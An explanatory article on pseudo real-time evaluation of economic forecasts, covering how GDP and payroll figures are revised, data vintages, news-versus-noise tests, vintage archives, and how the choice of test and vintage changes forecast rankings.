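# Pseudo real-time evaluation of macroeconomic forecasts with historical data vintages

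## Economic statistics and their revisions

Pseudo real-time evaluation tests economic forecasting models on a series of past dates. For each date, the evaluator gives the model only the data that a forecaster could have had at the time, then scores its forecasts against what happened afterwards.

Government agencies publish figures such as gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) quickly and from incomplete information, then correct them for years. A forecaster in 1985 did not have the GDP figures for 1984 that a database shows today. Economists call a whole data set as it stood on a given date a *vintage*. The *reference period* is the month or quarter that a figure describes, and a *revision* is the change from one published value to another for the same reference period.

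### How agencies publish and revise

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its GDP estimates on a fixed calendar. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) describes this calendar in detail. An "advance" estimate appears about a month after the quarter ends, followed by second and third estimates at monthly intervals. An annual update each September (July before 2018) revises at least the three preceding years. About every five years, a comprehensive update, often called a benchmark revision, covers much more of the history.

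Early GDP estimates include a good deal of extrapolation. Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, report that trend-based figures fill in about 25 percent of GDP's components in the advance estimate, 23 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third. Data from tax records and the large annual surveys become available only in later years.

Comprehensive updates also change how output is defined and calculated. In October 1999 BEA began to count software bought by businesses and government as investment rather than as an office expense. In 1996 it changed how it calculated "real" (inflation-adjusted) output. Until then it had valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so each change of base year altered growth rates, sometimes decades back. Under the chain-weighted method it adopted instead, changing the base year does not affect growth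 rates. The headline measure also changed, from gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents produce anywhere, to GDP, which counts what is produced within its borders.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment by surveying employers about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and publishes a first count of jobs about three weeks later. BLS has only 10 to 16 days to collect replies, and many employers miss the deadline. It adds their late replies in a second and a third estimate over the next two months. The figure then stays unchanged until the annual benchmark, when BLS aligns its survey with a near-complete count of jobs from the unemployment insurance tax system.

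Seasonal adjustment is another source of revisions. Seasonal swings in employment can outweigh all other changes. The first BLS estimates for January 2026 showed a fall of 2,649,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment and a rise of 130,000 after it. The agency estimates the seasonal pattern from the data, so each new year of observations also changes the estimated pattern for earlier years. Some series are revised only for this reason. The consumer price index is normally revised just once a year, with new seasonal factors, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Do Low Survey Response Rates Threaten Data Dependence?* (2025). Interest rates are never revised after publication.

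BLS revised its June 2025 jobs figure three times. It first reported a gain of 147,000, then a gain of 14,000 a month later and a loss of 13,000 a month after that. In February 2026, BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) applied the annual benchmark and new seasonal factors, which changed the figure to a loss of 20,000. The same release lowered the level of employment in March 2025 by 898,000 and job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Before seasonal adjustment, the benchmark revision lowered employment by 0.5 percent, compared with an average absolute revision of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years.

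GDP figures can keep changing for many years. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, traced the annualized growth of US real output in the first quarter of 1977 through 93 quarterly vintages. The estimate began at 5.2 percent in May 1977. The annual revision that summer raised it to 7.5, and later annual revisions moved it to 7.3 and then, in August 1979, to 8.9. The benchmark revision of late 1980 raised it to 9.6, and a small change in 1982 brought it back to 8.9. The benchmark revision of late 1985, which also moved the base year from 1972 to 1982, cut it to 5.6. Later revisions changed it to 6.0, 5.3 and 4.9, and it stood at 5.0 in early 2000. The first and last values differ by only 0.2 points, despite the much larger revisions in between.

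### The data triangle

Researchers arrange successive vintages in a table, with reference periods in rows and vintages in columns. The excerpt below is from the US real GDP table in Clements and Galvão. The figures are billions of inflation-adjusted dollars at an annual rate, and each vintage dates from the middle of its quarter.

| Reference quarter | 2013Q2 vintage | 2013Q3 vintage | 2013Q4 vintage | 2014Q1 vintage | 2014Q2 vintage | 2014Q3 vintage | 2014Q4 vintage |
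|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013Q1 | **13750.1** | 15583.9 | 15583.9 | 15583.9 | 15583.9 | 15538.4 | 15538.4 |
| 2013Q2 | | **15648.7** | 15679.7 | 15679.7 | 15679.7 | 15606.6 | 15606.6 |
| 2013Q3 | | | **15790.1** | 15839.3 | 15839.3 | 15779.9 | 15779.9 |
| 2013Q4 | | | | **15965.6** | 15942.3 | 15916.2 | 15916.2 |
| 2014Q1 | | | | | **15946.6** | 15831.7 | 15831.7 |
| 2014Q2 | | | | | | **15985.7** | 16010.4 |
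| 2014Q3 | | | | | | | **16150.6** |

y(t, v) denotes the value for reference period t in vintage v. Each row shows the history of one quarter's figure, and each column shows everything a forecaster could download on one date. The bold cells form the first-release diagonal, which contains the earliest archived value for each quarter. The rightmost column is the newest vintage, which users now get by default.

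The first row of the table jumps by 13 percent between the 2013Q2 and 2013Q3 vintages because the comprehensive update of mid-2013 restated GDP in the prices of a later year. The jump does not reflect economic growth, so a growth rate has to be calculated from two cells in the same column. A program that used cells along the diagonal would wrongly calculate growth of 13.8 percent in a single quarter.

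Revisions can also move levels and growth rates in opposite directions. Between the 2014Q2 and 2014Q3 vintages, BEA lowered its estimate of the 2013Q3 level, but annualised growth for that quarter rose from 4.1 to 4.5 percent because the 2013Q2 level was lowered by more. The first release had put growth in 2013Q3 at 2.8 percent.

A single column also mixes figures at different stages of revision. In the 2014Q4 vintage, the 2014Q3 figure is a first release, while the 2013Q1 figure has been through both an annual and a comprehensive update. This affects the coefficients of any model fitted on that column.

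### How large revisions are

Fixler and colleagues report that, for 1999 to 2022, the mean absolute revision of real GDP growth from the advance estimate to the latest one was 1.21 percentage points at an annual rate. The revision to the latest value was nearly as large from the second estimate (1.18 points) and the third (1.19 points), so most of the revision comes after the first three months. BEA (2026) reports a smaller average gap of 0.52 points between the advance and third estimates over 2000–2024, and says it has been shrinking, but that gap covers only the first 90 days.

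Components are revised more than the total. The mean absolute revision, calculated the same way, is 1.08 points for consumer spending, 4.08 for its durable goods component and 8.31 for business structures.

For payroll employment, the absolute revision between the BLS's first and third estimates has averaged 57,000 jobs since 1979. In 2021 the average was 181,000, and the estimate for November of that year rose from 210,000 to 647,000. The share of employers who answer the survey has fallen from about 60 percent before the pandemic to under 45 percent, which might be expected to make early figures less accurate. In March 2025, San Francisco Fed researchers compared first and second releases and found that revisions since 2022 were close to their 1990–2019 average. A few months later, the first revision to the June figure lowered it by 133,000 jobs.

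### News and noise

Besides the size of a revision, a forecaster wants to know whether it is predictable when the first figure comes out, because a good model could exploit a predictable revision. The standard distinction comes from N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro. Let F be the first release, L a later value for the same period, and R = L − F the revision.

A *news revision* adds information that nobody could have predicted from the first release. F is then an efficient forecast of L, so R has no correlation with F, and

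Var(L) = Var(F) + Var(R).

Later values vary more than first releases, because a good forecast is always smoother than the thing it forecasts.

A *noise revision* removes measurement error. Here F = L + e, where the error e has no correlation with L, and

Var(F) = Var(L) + Var(e).

Later values vary less. This is the basis of the *variance test*, which checks whether the standard deviation of the series rises or falls from one release to the next.

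The *predictability test* regresses R on F. Under news the slope is zero. Under noise R = −e, and the slope is −Var(e) / [Var(L) + Var(e)]. Suppose true growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The slope is then −1/(4 + 1) = −0.2, so a first release 3 points above average should be revised down by 0.6 points on average. A companion regression of R on L has a zero slope under noise and a positive slope under news. Clements and Galvão point out that a series can fail both tests, in which case its revisions are neither pure news nor pure noise, or pass both, in which case the sample is too uninformative to settle the question.

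Whether revisions are news or noise depends partly on how the statistical office processes its source data. In Clements and Galvão's model, the source data equal the truth plus an error. If the office publishes them unchanged, the revisions are noise. If it shrinks them towards the value predicted from past growth, the revisions are news, provided the weight on the new data equals the variance of true surprises divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With the numbers above and no persistence in growth, the weight is 4/5, so the office itself removes the 0.2 that an outsider could otherwise have predicted.

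Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, applied both tests to five successive estimates of US GNP growth for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982, all using the same definitions. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimate, which BEA made before the quarter was over, to 4.6 in the final one. The revisions were not significantly correlated with the earlier estimates, and neither Treasury bill rates nor stock returns helped predict them. These results fit the pattern of news, but the revisions were still large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points from the 15-day estimate to the final one.

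Earlier work by Mankiw, Shapiro and David Runkle had indicated that revisions to the money stock reflected noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that BEA staff meet to adjust their estimates before release, while the Federal Reserve may be reluctant to use such discretion because it both measures the money stock and tries to control it.

Later findings are more mixed. Clements and Galvão cite a study in which Clements compared the first and fifteenth estimates of 25 US variables over 1970–2007. Revisions looked like news for nine variables and noise for seven, while the other nine looked like neither or could not be classified as one or the other. Aruoba, in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major US series do not average zero and are predictable from information available when the first estimate was announced. Hecq, Jacobs and Stamatogiannis (2016), in *Testing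 for News and Noise in Non-Stationary Time Series*, found that revisions to US real GNP are neither news nor noise reduction.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mankiw and Shapiro had few observations, tried only a handful of predictors, and acknowledged that their tests had limited power. When they extended the sample back to 1968, they found some predictability, which they attributed to imperfect corrections for changed definitions. Also, revisions that can't be predicted from the first release may still be predictable from other information available at the time.

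Mean revisions also depend on the level of detail. In Fixler and colleagues' data, the mean revision from advance to latest estimate is 0.00 points for real GDP growth but +3.04 for business structures. With a standard deviation of 10.3 over 96 quarters, the latter is nearly three standard errors from zero if the quarters are independent. Errors in the components seem to cancel in total GDP, luck that the BEA economist George Jaszi called the "guardian angel of national income estimators". Treating revisions as news is therefore a fair first approximation for US GDP growth, but forecasters have to check whether it holds for other series.

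### Archives of past vintages

This work requires a record of the figures as they stood before later revisions. The main one for US data is the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, report that they and a group of students typed in much of it from old printed publications. Its quarterly vintages begin in November 1965 and show the data as they stood on the 15th day of the middle month of each quarter. For most variables, each vintage reaches back to 1947. When the compilers could not establish when a figure had become public, they left it out until they were sure it had. The data set now offers complete vintage histories, along with separate files of first, second and third releases for selected variables. The record for payrolls starts slightly earlier, with first revisions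 from July 1963 in the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps two more archives. FRED-MD is a monthly panel of more than 100 US series for researchers who forecast with many predictors. Its observations begin in 1959, but its vintages begin only in August 1999. ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data) holds revision histories for individual series, with start dates that vary by series.

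ALFRED's earliest value for a quarter may not be the first release. If its vintages of a series start in 1996, the oldest value for a quarter in 1980 already includes sixteen years of revisions. A program that treats the oldest value as the first release will therefore be wrong for every quarter before the vintages begin.

Data can also be missing. Because of the federal government shutdown, BLS never collected the household survey data used to calculate the unemployment rate for October 2025, and it published no first payroll estimate for that month.

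Studies that describe their sample as running "from 1960" have observations from that year, but the vintages start later. For a small quarterly model of output, unemployment and interest rates, vintages exist for forecasts made from late 1965 onward. For a model that uses a hundred monthly predictors, the FRED-MD archive contains data for 1960 to the middle of 1999 only as they looked in August 1999 or later. A test on that panel's own vintages can therefore start no earlier than August 1999, unless the researcher rebuilds older data sets from other sources. This leaves about 27 years, with three recessions (2001, 2007–09 and 2020).

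### Scoring a forecast

The *forecast origin* is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and the *horizon* is the number of months or quarters from that date to the period being forecast. On 15 November 2013, a forecaster had GDP data up to the third quarter. A forecast of the fourth quarter, which was already under way, has a horizon of zero by this definition. Some studies count from the last observation instead and give it a horizon of one.

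The usual yardstick for a new model is an *AR benchmark* (AR for autoregressive), a forecast from a regression of a series on its own recent values. In its simplest form,

forecast growth = c + φ × latest growth.

This example uses illustrative values of c = 1.8 and φ = 0.3, which a real test would re-estimate at each origin. The latest growth figure on 15 November 2013 was 2.8 percent, so the forecast is 1.8 + 0.3 × 2.8, or about 2.6 percent. The table below repeats this calculation for four origins, using growth rates from the GDP triangle, and adds forecasts from an invented rival model.

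| Forecast origin | Quarter forecast | Latest growth available | AR forecast | Rival forecast | First release | 2014Q4 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2013 | 2013Q4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Feb 2014 | 2014Q1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| May 2014 | 2014Q2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Aug 2014 | 2014Q3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The usual measure of inaccuracy is the *root mean squared forecast error* (RMSFE), the square root of the average squared error. Against the first releases, the AR errors are 0.6, −2.7, 2.1 and 0.5. Their squares average 3.08, so the RMSFE is 1.75 points. The rival model's is 1.49. Studies usually report the ratio of the model's RMSFE to the benchmark's, here 0.85, and a value below 1 means the model was more accurate.

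Against the 2014Q4 vintage, the same forecasts give an RMSFE of 2.87 for the benchmark and 2.58 for the rival, a ratio of 0.90. Most of the difference comes from 2014Q1, which BEA initially reported as a standstill and later as a contraction. Four forecasts are far too few to rank two models, but they show that changing the evaluation vintage can move the measured error by more than changing the model does.

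## Four ways to test a forecasting model

The AR forecast of 2.6 percent for the fourth quarter of 2013 started from the growth figure available that November, 2.8 percent. In the 2014Q4 vintage, that figure is 4.5 percent, and the same equation gives a forecast of 3.2 percent. Nobody could have made the second forecast in November 2013, because it uses later revisions, but many published tests of forecasting models use only forecasts of this kind.

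### What each test removes

A test on past data can benefit from hindsight in several ways. The model's coefficients may reflect outcomes from after the forecast origin. The model may use figures that agencies had not yet published, or later revisions of figures they had. The researcher, who knows how the period turned out, may also have used that knowledge to choose the variables or the type of model.

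A *latest-data test* uses the newest vintage, V. At each forecast origin s, the evaluator fits the model on the observations for reference periods up to s, written y(t, V) for t ≤ s, and makes a forecast. This only keeps later outcomes out of the fitting. Since the evaluator usually cuts all series at the same month, the model also gets some figures before they were published. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009) used ten monthly indicators, seven published with a one-month delay and three with a two-month delay. A common cut-off gives the model an extra month of data for those three.

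In a *release-lag test*, the evaluator uses the same revised numbers but drops from each series any values the agencies had not yet published at s. This reproduces the *ragged edge*, the uneven end of a data panel whose series are published with different delays. The evaluator needs past release calendars to do this.

A *vintage test* uses y(t, s), the archived column for the forecast origin. That column excludes later revisions and figures not yet published at that date, but the researcher still knows what happened next.

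A *live test* scores forecasts recorded before the agency published the outcome. It is the only test that rules out every kind of hindsight about the outcome, which matters especially for pretrained models, whose training data may include past outcomes. It is also slow. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) reported on indexes that had been published monthly since May 1989. After two years, the live record contained only one recession, which began in 1990.

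| Test | Data the model uses at origin s | Hindsight removed | Hindsight left | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-data | Newest vintage, all series cut at s | Outcomes after s in the fitting | Unpublished figures, revisions, choice of model and variables | Pseudo out-of-sample; sometimes pseudo real-time |
| Release-lag | Newest vintage, each series cut at its last figure published by s | Outcomes after s, unpublished figures | Revisions, choice of model and variables | Pseudo real-time, in nowcasting |
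| Vintage | Archived vintage available at s | Outcomes after s, unpublished figures, revisions | Choice of model and variables | Real-time, ex ante, point-in-time |
| Live | Whatever the forecaster had at s | All hindsight about the outcome | None in the forecasts, though forecasters may report only their successes | True out-of-sample |

These definitions concern the data that go into the model. The evaluator separately chooses which published figure to count as the outcome, and can use an early or a late release in any of the four tests.

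### Names in the literature

Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, distinguishes two of these tests. His *pseudo out-of-sample* exercise, which corresponds to the latest-data test, uses fully revised data, such as the vintage available when the researcher does the study, and fits the model at each origin only on periods up to that origin. By "fully revised" he means data that have been through the initial revisions and three annual rounds. His *real-time* exercise, which corresponds to the vintage test, follows the same steps with the vintages that existed at each origin.

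"Pseudo real-time" has no settled meaning. Taken literally, it would describe any test run afterwards that gives the model only the information available at the time. Papers on nowcasting (estimating figures for the current quarter before agencies publish them) often use it for release-lag tests. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) uses it for forecasts made with a fully revised index, which is a latest-data test.

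*Macro-Aware Time Series Forecasting via Hierarchical Mixed-Frequency Attention Models* (Oliveira, Wood and colleagues, 2026) recommends its archived vintages for "pseudo-out-of-sample" experiments, which in Clements's terms would be real-time ones. Because papers use these terms inconsistently, readers have to check which vintage the model used at each forecast origin and where the evaluator truncated it.

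### The leading index

Researchers worried about preliminary data before the current terms for these tests existed. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2001) cites a 1969 study by Cole in which using preliminary data doubled the error of some forecasts, and a 1986 study by Trivellato and Rettore that found much smaller effects.

Real-time analysis in its present form goes back to Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*. The index combines monthly US series that tend to turn before the wider economy, such as building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. Earlier evaluations used the revised index, either to measure how well an equation fitted the whole sample or to fit it on one part and forecast the rest. Diebold and Rudebusch instead used the provisional and partly revised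 index that forecasters had at each date, and refitted their equations as each month's data arrived.

They found a "substantial deterioration" in forecasting performance. The revised index had helped to predict industrial production, but the index as published at the time did not, and in many cases a regression of industrial production on its own past values did best. They suspected that changes in the index's composition were the cause. Its compilers had replaced components several times over the decades, and if they had favoured series that fitted past recessions, the revised index would appear to forecast better than the versions available at the time.

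McGuckin and Ozyildirim repeated the exercise with different equations. They forecast growth in the coincident index, a monthly measure of current activity built from employment, income, sales and industrial production, and averaged the mean squared error over 36 equations. For 1968–1988, the period Diebold and Rudebusch had studied, the AR benchmark had an average error of 10.9 (in scaled units). Adding the revised leading index cut the error by 37 percent, to 6.9. Adding the index as published cut it by only 8 percent, to 10.1, about a fifth of the gain from the revised index. The published index helped in 29 of the 36 equations, and McGuckin and Ozyildirim concluded that the index is useful and that the earlier negative result came from the choice of equations.

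Heij and colleagues then tested vintages from 1989 to 2009 and found the opposite pattern. The index cut the mean squared error of industrial production forecasts by 7 to 15 percent, depending on the horizon, but did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. They suggest that smaller revisions to industrial production after 1989 may explain part of the improvement. They also object to a companion paper by McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Victor Zarnowitz, because most of its equations forecast growth over a span of months that has partly passed by the time of the forecast.

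Another of their objections also applies to Diebold and Rudebusch. These studies took the leading index from old vintages but took past values of the target series from final data. The AR benchmark therefore had better data than the index, which makes it harder for the index to show any gain. The journal version, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), calls this mixture "popular but unrealistic". By the definitions above, Diebold and Rudebusch's study, which founded real-time analysis, was a vintage test for the index and a latest-data test for the target series.

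### Hard cases

Mixed tests like this one are common, and it makes sense to judge them by their least strict input.

Agencies never revise interest rates, so a regression of an interest rate on its own past gives the same forecasts in a latest-data test as in a vintage test. This no longer holds when the model includes other variables. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, forecast US interest rates jointly with inflation and unemployment. His model's range of likely interest rates differed between the two tests because the other series had values missing at the forecast origin.

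Suppose a researcher in 2016 builds a recession model from variables that had proved useful by then, and tests it on the archived vintages of 1990. The data are those available in 1990, so this is a vintage test. But the choice of variables reflects what economists learned from the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–09. Stark and Croushore accept that nobody can do much about this advantage, since it comes with any progress in knowledge.

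An experiment by McGuckin and Ozyildirim shows roughly how much the compilers' hindsight matters. The compilers changed the leading index in 1996, adding the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and dropping an index of materials prices that had deteriorated. McGuckin and Ozyildirim rebuilt the leading index from the vintages of 1989 to 2002, once with the 1989 list of components and once with the 1996 list. For 1989–1996, when the newer list did not yet exist, the two lists cut the benchmark's error by almost the same amount, 16 and 17 percent, so hindsight improved the forecasts very little in those years. Over the whole period to 2002, the 1996 list cut the error by 12 percent, while the 1989 list raised it by 2 percent, and most of that difference arose after the compilers had chosen the new list.

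This is reassuring for an index that a few specialists revise occasionally. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, they ran no formal fitting exercises to improve its forecasts. Hindsight could help far more when a researcher searches a hundred variables for the best historical fit.

The study by Oliveira and colleagues is harder to classify. They train a neural network to trade 55 futures contracts, using daily prices and the FRED-MD panel. They state that their macroeconomic inputs, which begin in December 1959, are point-in-time vintages. This is consistent with the test period, 2005 to 2024, because FRED-MD vintages exist for all of it and each contains decades of history. But the futures prices begin in the 1990s, before the first FRED-MD vintage, so the network's earliest training dates have no vintage of their own. They mention no substitute in the data section. They also describe a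 panel of 127 variables, although the first vintage had 112 series, according to *MACROCAST* (2026), a paper introducing a pretrained forecasting model.

How much this matters depends on which data filled the gap. If Oliveira and colleagues used the August 1999 vintage for all earlier dates, the gap causes no look-ahead bias, because that vintage was public years before the first forecast in 2005. If they used a recent download, the network learned from revisions that nobody had in 2005. Either way, "point-in-time data since 1959" can describe only the history inside each vintage.

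Some vintage tests also use rebuilt vintages where the originals are missing. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) makes its first forecasts in November 2006, but ALFRED has no vintages of the inflation-adjusted money stock from before January 2014. The author rebuilt them by dividing old vintages of the money stock by old vintages of consumer prices. Since both inputs were public at the time, this remains a vintage test, though the rebuilt series may differ slightly from the one forecasters saw.

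### How much the kind of test changes the results

Stark and Croushore ran the most direct comparison. They used a regression of output growth on its last four values to forecast the next quarter, for every quarter from late 1965 to 1999. They ran it once with the vintage available at each forecast origin and once with the August 1999 vintage cut off at that origin. They expected the revised data to give smaller errors, but for output it did not. Scored against the August 1999 figures, the RMSFE was 3.59 points with the old vintages and 3.62 with the revised data.

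The four forecasts from the GDP example behave in the same way. With the same coefficients but inputs from the 2014Q4 vintage, the AR benchmark has an RMSFE of about 3.0 points against that vintage's outcomes, slightly worse than the 2.9 it had with the original inputs.

Equal averages can hide large differences between individual forecasts. Stark and Croushore forecast growth in the fourth quarter of 1975 from every available vintage, using the same sample period each time (1947 to the third quarter of 1975). The forecasts ranged from 4.89 to 10.68 percent. Errors also differed over five-year periods. In 1970–1974 the old vintages gave the smaller RMSFE for output (4.39 against 4.86), but in the second half of the decade the revised data did slightly better. Each period contains only twenty forecasts, and Stark and Croushore had not established whether the differences were statistically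 significant.

Inflation behaved as they had expected. The RMSFE was 1.35 points on the latest data and 1.73 in the vintage test, and the latest data gave the smaller error in every sub-period. (For these figures they scored the vintage forecasts against the last vintage before each benchmark revision, so the outcomes differ as well as the inputs.) The algebra of an autoregression suggests why inflation is more sensitive. If a forecast is

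c + φ₁ × last value + φ₂ × value before that,

and an agency revises those two values by r₁ and r₂, the forecast moves by φ₁r₁ + φ₂r₂. In the GDP example φ₁ is 0.3, so an upward revision of 1.7 points moved the forecast by 0.5. Inflation is more persistent than output growth, which means larger coefficients, and more of each revision passes into the forecast.

Stark and Croushore illustrate the danger with an invented analyst called Frank Forecaster. Frank reads that a published model had an RMSFE of 4.85 points for output growth and 1.90 for inflation over 1975–1979. He fits a simple model to the latest data, gets 4.36 and 1.53 for the same years, and concludes that his model is better. But both models are the same four-lag autoregression. The published results used the data available at the time, and this difference alone made Frank's model look 10 percent better for output and 19 percent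 better for inflation. So a new model's errors on the latest data don't show whether it would have beaten forecasts that people made at the time.

Comparing two models within the same test is safer because both are tested with the same hindsight, but their ranking can still change. Robertson and Tallman (1998), in *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*, argue that the choice of vintage can affect which model forecasts better and by how much, at least at short horizons. Their example is again the leading index. According to Stark and Croushore's summary, the real-time index did not improve forecasts of industrial production but may have been useful for forecasting real GNP or GDP. Robertson and Tallman left open whether the same is true of other revised series, such as measures of the money stock.

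Pfarrhofer examined rankings more systematically by comparing twelve versions of a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each series depends on the recent values of all of them. The versions differed in the number of series, whether the coefficients could drift over time, and whether they included a few factors summarizing a larger panel of series. He forecast inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate one month, three months and a year ahead, for the US from about 2000 and for the euro area from about 2004, both until early 2019. He scored every forecast against the final vintage, so his latest-data test and his vintage test differed only in their input data.

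Pfarrhofer compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. He ranked the models by the probability their forecasts had given to the actual outcomes of the three series together. For the US, τ was close to 1 for much of the period, especially after 2010, but three months ahead it fell to about zero during and just after the 2007–09 recession. For the euro area one month ahead, it was around zero or negative for long stretches. The small model with constant coefficients and no extra factors came first in the latest-data test and second to last in the vintage test. A year ahead, the two tests gave similar rankings in both economies, except in some limited periods.

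Pfarrhofer's vintage and latest-data tests agreed well for the US, but not on every measure. When he ranked the models by the absolute errors of their point forecasts, series by series, the one-month rankings from the two tests were almost unrelated before the 2007–09 recession. The vintage test differs from the latest-data test in both revisions and missing recent values, and he ran no release-lag test to separate the two effects. Euro-area series come out later and less regularly than US ones, so delays may account for much of the disagreement there.

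Heij and colleagues found that methods can differ in how much they gain from revised data. In real time, a regression on a few summary factors from the ten leading indicators had the smallest error for both targets at all three horizons, but it lost that lead with final data. They also tested the models on vintages from one to twenty years after each forecast origin. With later vintages, the factor method became relatively worse and the official leading index, in most cases, relatively better. In forecasts of the coincident index, the leading index beat the AR benchmark only with vintages from about five years or more after the forecast.

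### The case for latest-data tests

Despite these results, latest-data tests remain common, for some good reasons. They allow longer samples. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) uses the July 2024 FRED-MD vintage with data from January 1960, and a vintage test on the same panel would have missed most of the recessions since 1960. Latest-data tests are also easier to run because they need only one file. Heij and colleagues used only ten predictors in their vintage test, partly because vintages of larger panels did not exist yet.

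There is also an argument in principle for using revised data. The 2024 paper tests whether common factors from a large panel help to predict 14 US series one month ahead, and for 13 of them at least one of its tests gives a significant result. This can be read as a test of whether the state of many parts of the economy this month carries information about one series next month. When an agency published each figure doesn't matter for that question, and using first releases would only add measurement error. Clements similarly recommends pseudo out-of-sample exercises for judging how well a model forecasts the true data, and reserves real-time exercises for questions such as whether a model beats a survey of forecasters.

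The latest vintage is not quite the true data either. Its last few years have been only lightly revised, so the quality of the data changes in the period where many tests have most of their forecasts. Seasonal adjustment is a subtler problem. Agencies keep re-estimating the seasonal pattern, so the adjusted figure for March 1990 in a current file depends partly on later data, and cutting the file at March 1990 doesn't remove this. Stark and Croushore add that economists rarely choose a model with data revisions in mind, so a sound one should do well on any vintage. On this view, even a researcher with no interest in practical forecasting should want the vintage test as a check on robustness.

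A researcher can combine the two by running the latest-data test from 1960 and both tests from 1999, then checking whether the rankings agree over the shared period. Pfarrhofer's results suggest that they usually will for forecasts a year ahead. For forecasts one month ahead, the rankings may differ, in which case the longer sample may not show which models forecast best in real time.

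## What a forecaster could know on a given date

A vintage test gives a model the data as they stood at each forecast origin. Economists call everything a forecaster could have known on that date the *information set*. Some archives supply a complete data set for each date, but ALFRED stores the history of each series separately, so the researcher has to assemble the information set.

### The as-of rule

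ALFRED stores each published value with two dates, the first and last day on which it was the current figure. For job growth in June 2025, which BLS revised three times, the records amount to this:

| Job growth in June 2025 | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|
| +147,000 | 3 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| +14,000 | 1 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| −13,000 | 5 September 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
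| −20,000 | 11 February 2026 | no end date yet |

The value known at a forecast origin is the one whose interval contains that date. For an origin of 11 November 2025, that value is a loss of 13,000 jobs. Each interval includes its start and end dates, according to FRED's *Real-Time Periods*, so the value is a gain of 14,000 for an origin of 4 September and a loss of 13,000 for an origin of 5 September.

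To rebuild the whole information set at origin o:

1. For each series, keep the archived values with start date ≤ o ≤ end date.
2. Check that no reference period has more than one value left. Two values mean that the intervals overlap, which is an error in the data.
3. Leave any reference period without a value empty.
4. Calculate growth rates, averages and other transformations from the values kept.
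5. Fit the model, make the forecast, and start again from step 1 for the next origin.

Programs can break this rule in several ways. For example, FRED and ALFRED share the same web addresses, and FRED sets the date to today unless the user changes it. A script that omits the dates therefore downloads the newest vintage, and nothing in the file looks wrong.

End dates can also leak information. A model could infer from a record ending on 10 February 2026 that BLS changed the figure the next day. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, uses end dates only to select records, never as a model input, and treats each origin as the end of the day because archives record dates but not times. BLS publishes its jobs report at 8:30 a.m., so a forecaster at 8:00 a.m. on 5 September did not yet have that day's figures. Ahmed suggests rerunning the test with every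 release delayed by one business day to see whether this timing affects the results.

Some archives hold only periodic snapshots, so the researcher should use the last snapshot on or before the forecast origin, even if it is slightly out of date. For an origin of 1 December, the Philadelphia Fed's mid-November vintage lacks the second GDP estimate, which BEA publishes in late November. The next quarterly vintage includes that estimate, but also two and a half months of data released after the origin.

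The table below applies the rule to five series on 11 November 2025. A federal shutdown that began on 1 October had delayed several releases, so the table also shows what a forecaster would have had on that date in an ordinary year.

| Series | Usual publication | Newest figure, ordinary year | Newest figure, 11 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | Daily | 10 November | 10 November |
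| Payroll employment | First Friday of the next month | October | August |
| Consumer price index | Middle of the next month | September | September |
| Industrial production | Middle of the next month | September | August |
| Real GDP | End of the month after the quarter | Third quarter | Second quarter |

For this date, a test that assumes fixed release delays would wrongly include payroll figures for September and October, although BLS had published neither.

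### Filling the ragged edge

Even in an ordinary year, the five series end in different months. Most forecasting models need a complete table, so the researcher has to deal with the empty cells at the bottom.

The simplest way to fill a missing value is to carry forward the last one. For a series in levels, this assumes no change since the last observation. If prices rise 0.3 percent a month and two months are missing, the filled index is 0.6 percent too low. Carrying forward the last growth rate avoids this error but assumes that the economy kept its earlier pace, which is least likely to hold at the start of a recession. Ahmed allows carrying forward if the model also receives a marker for missing values. He rules out filling a gap backward from a later value, because nobody had that value at the time. Interpolating between two neighbouring months has the same problem if the later month's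 value was published after the forecast origin.

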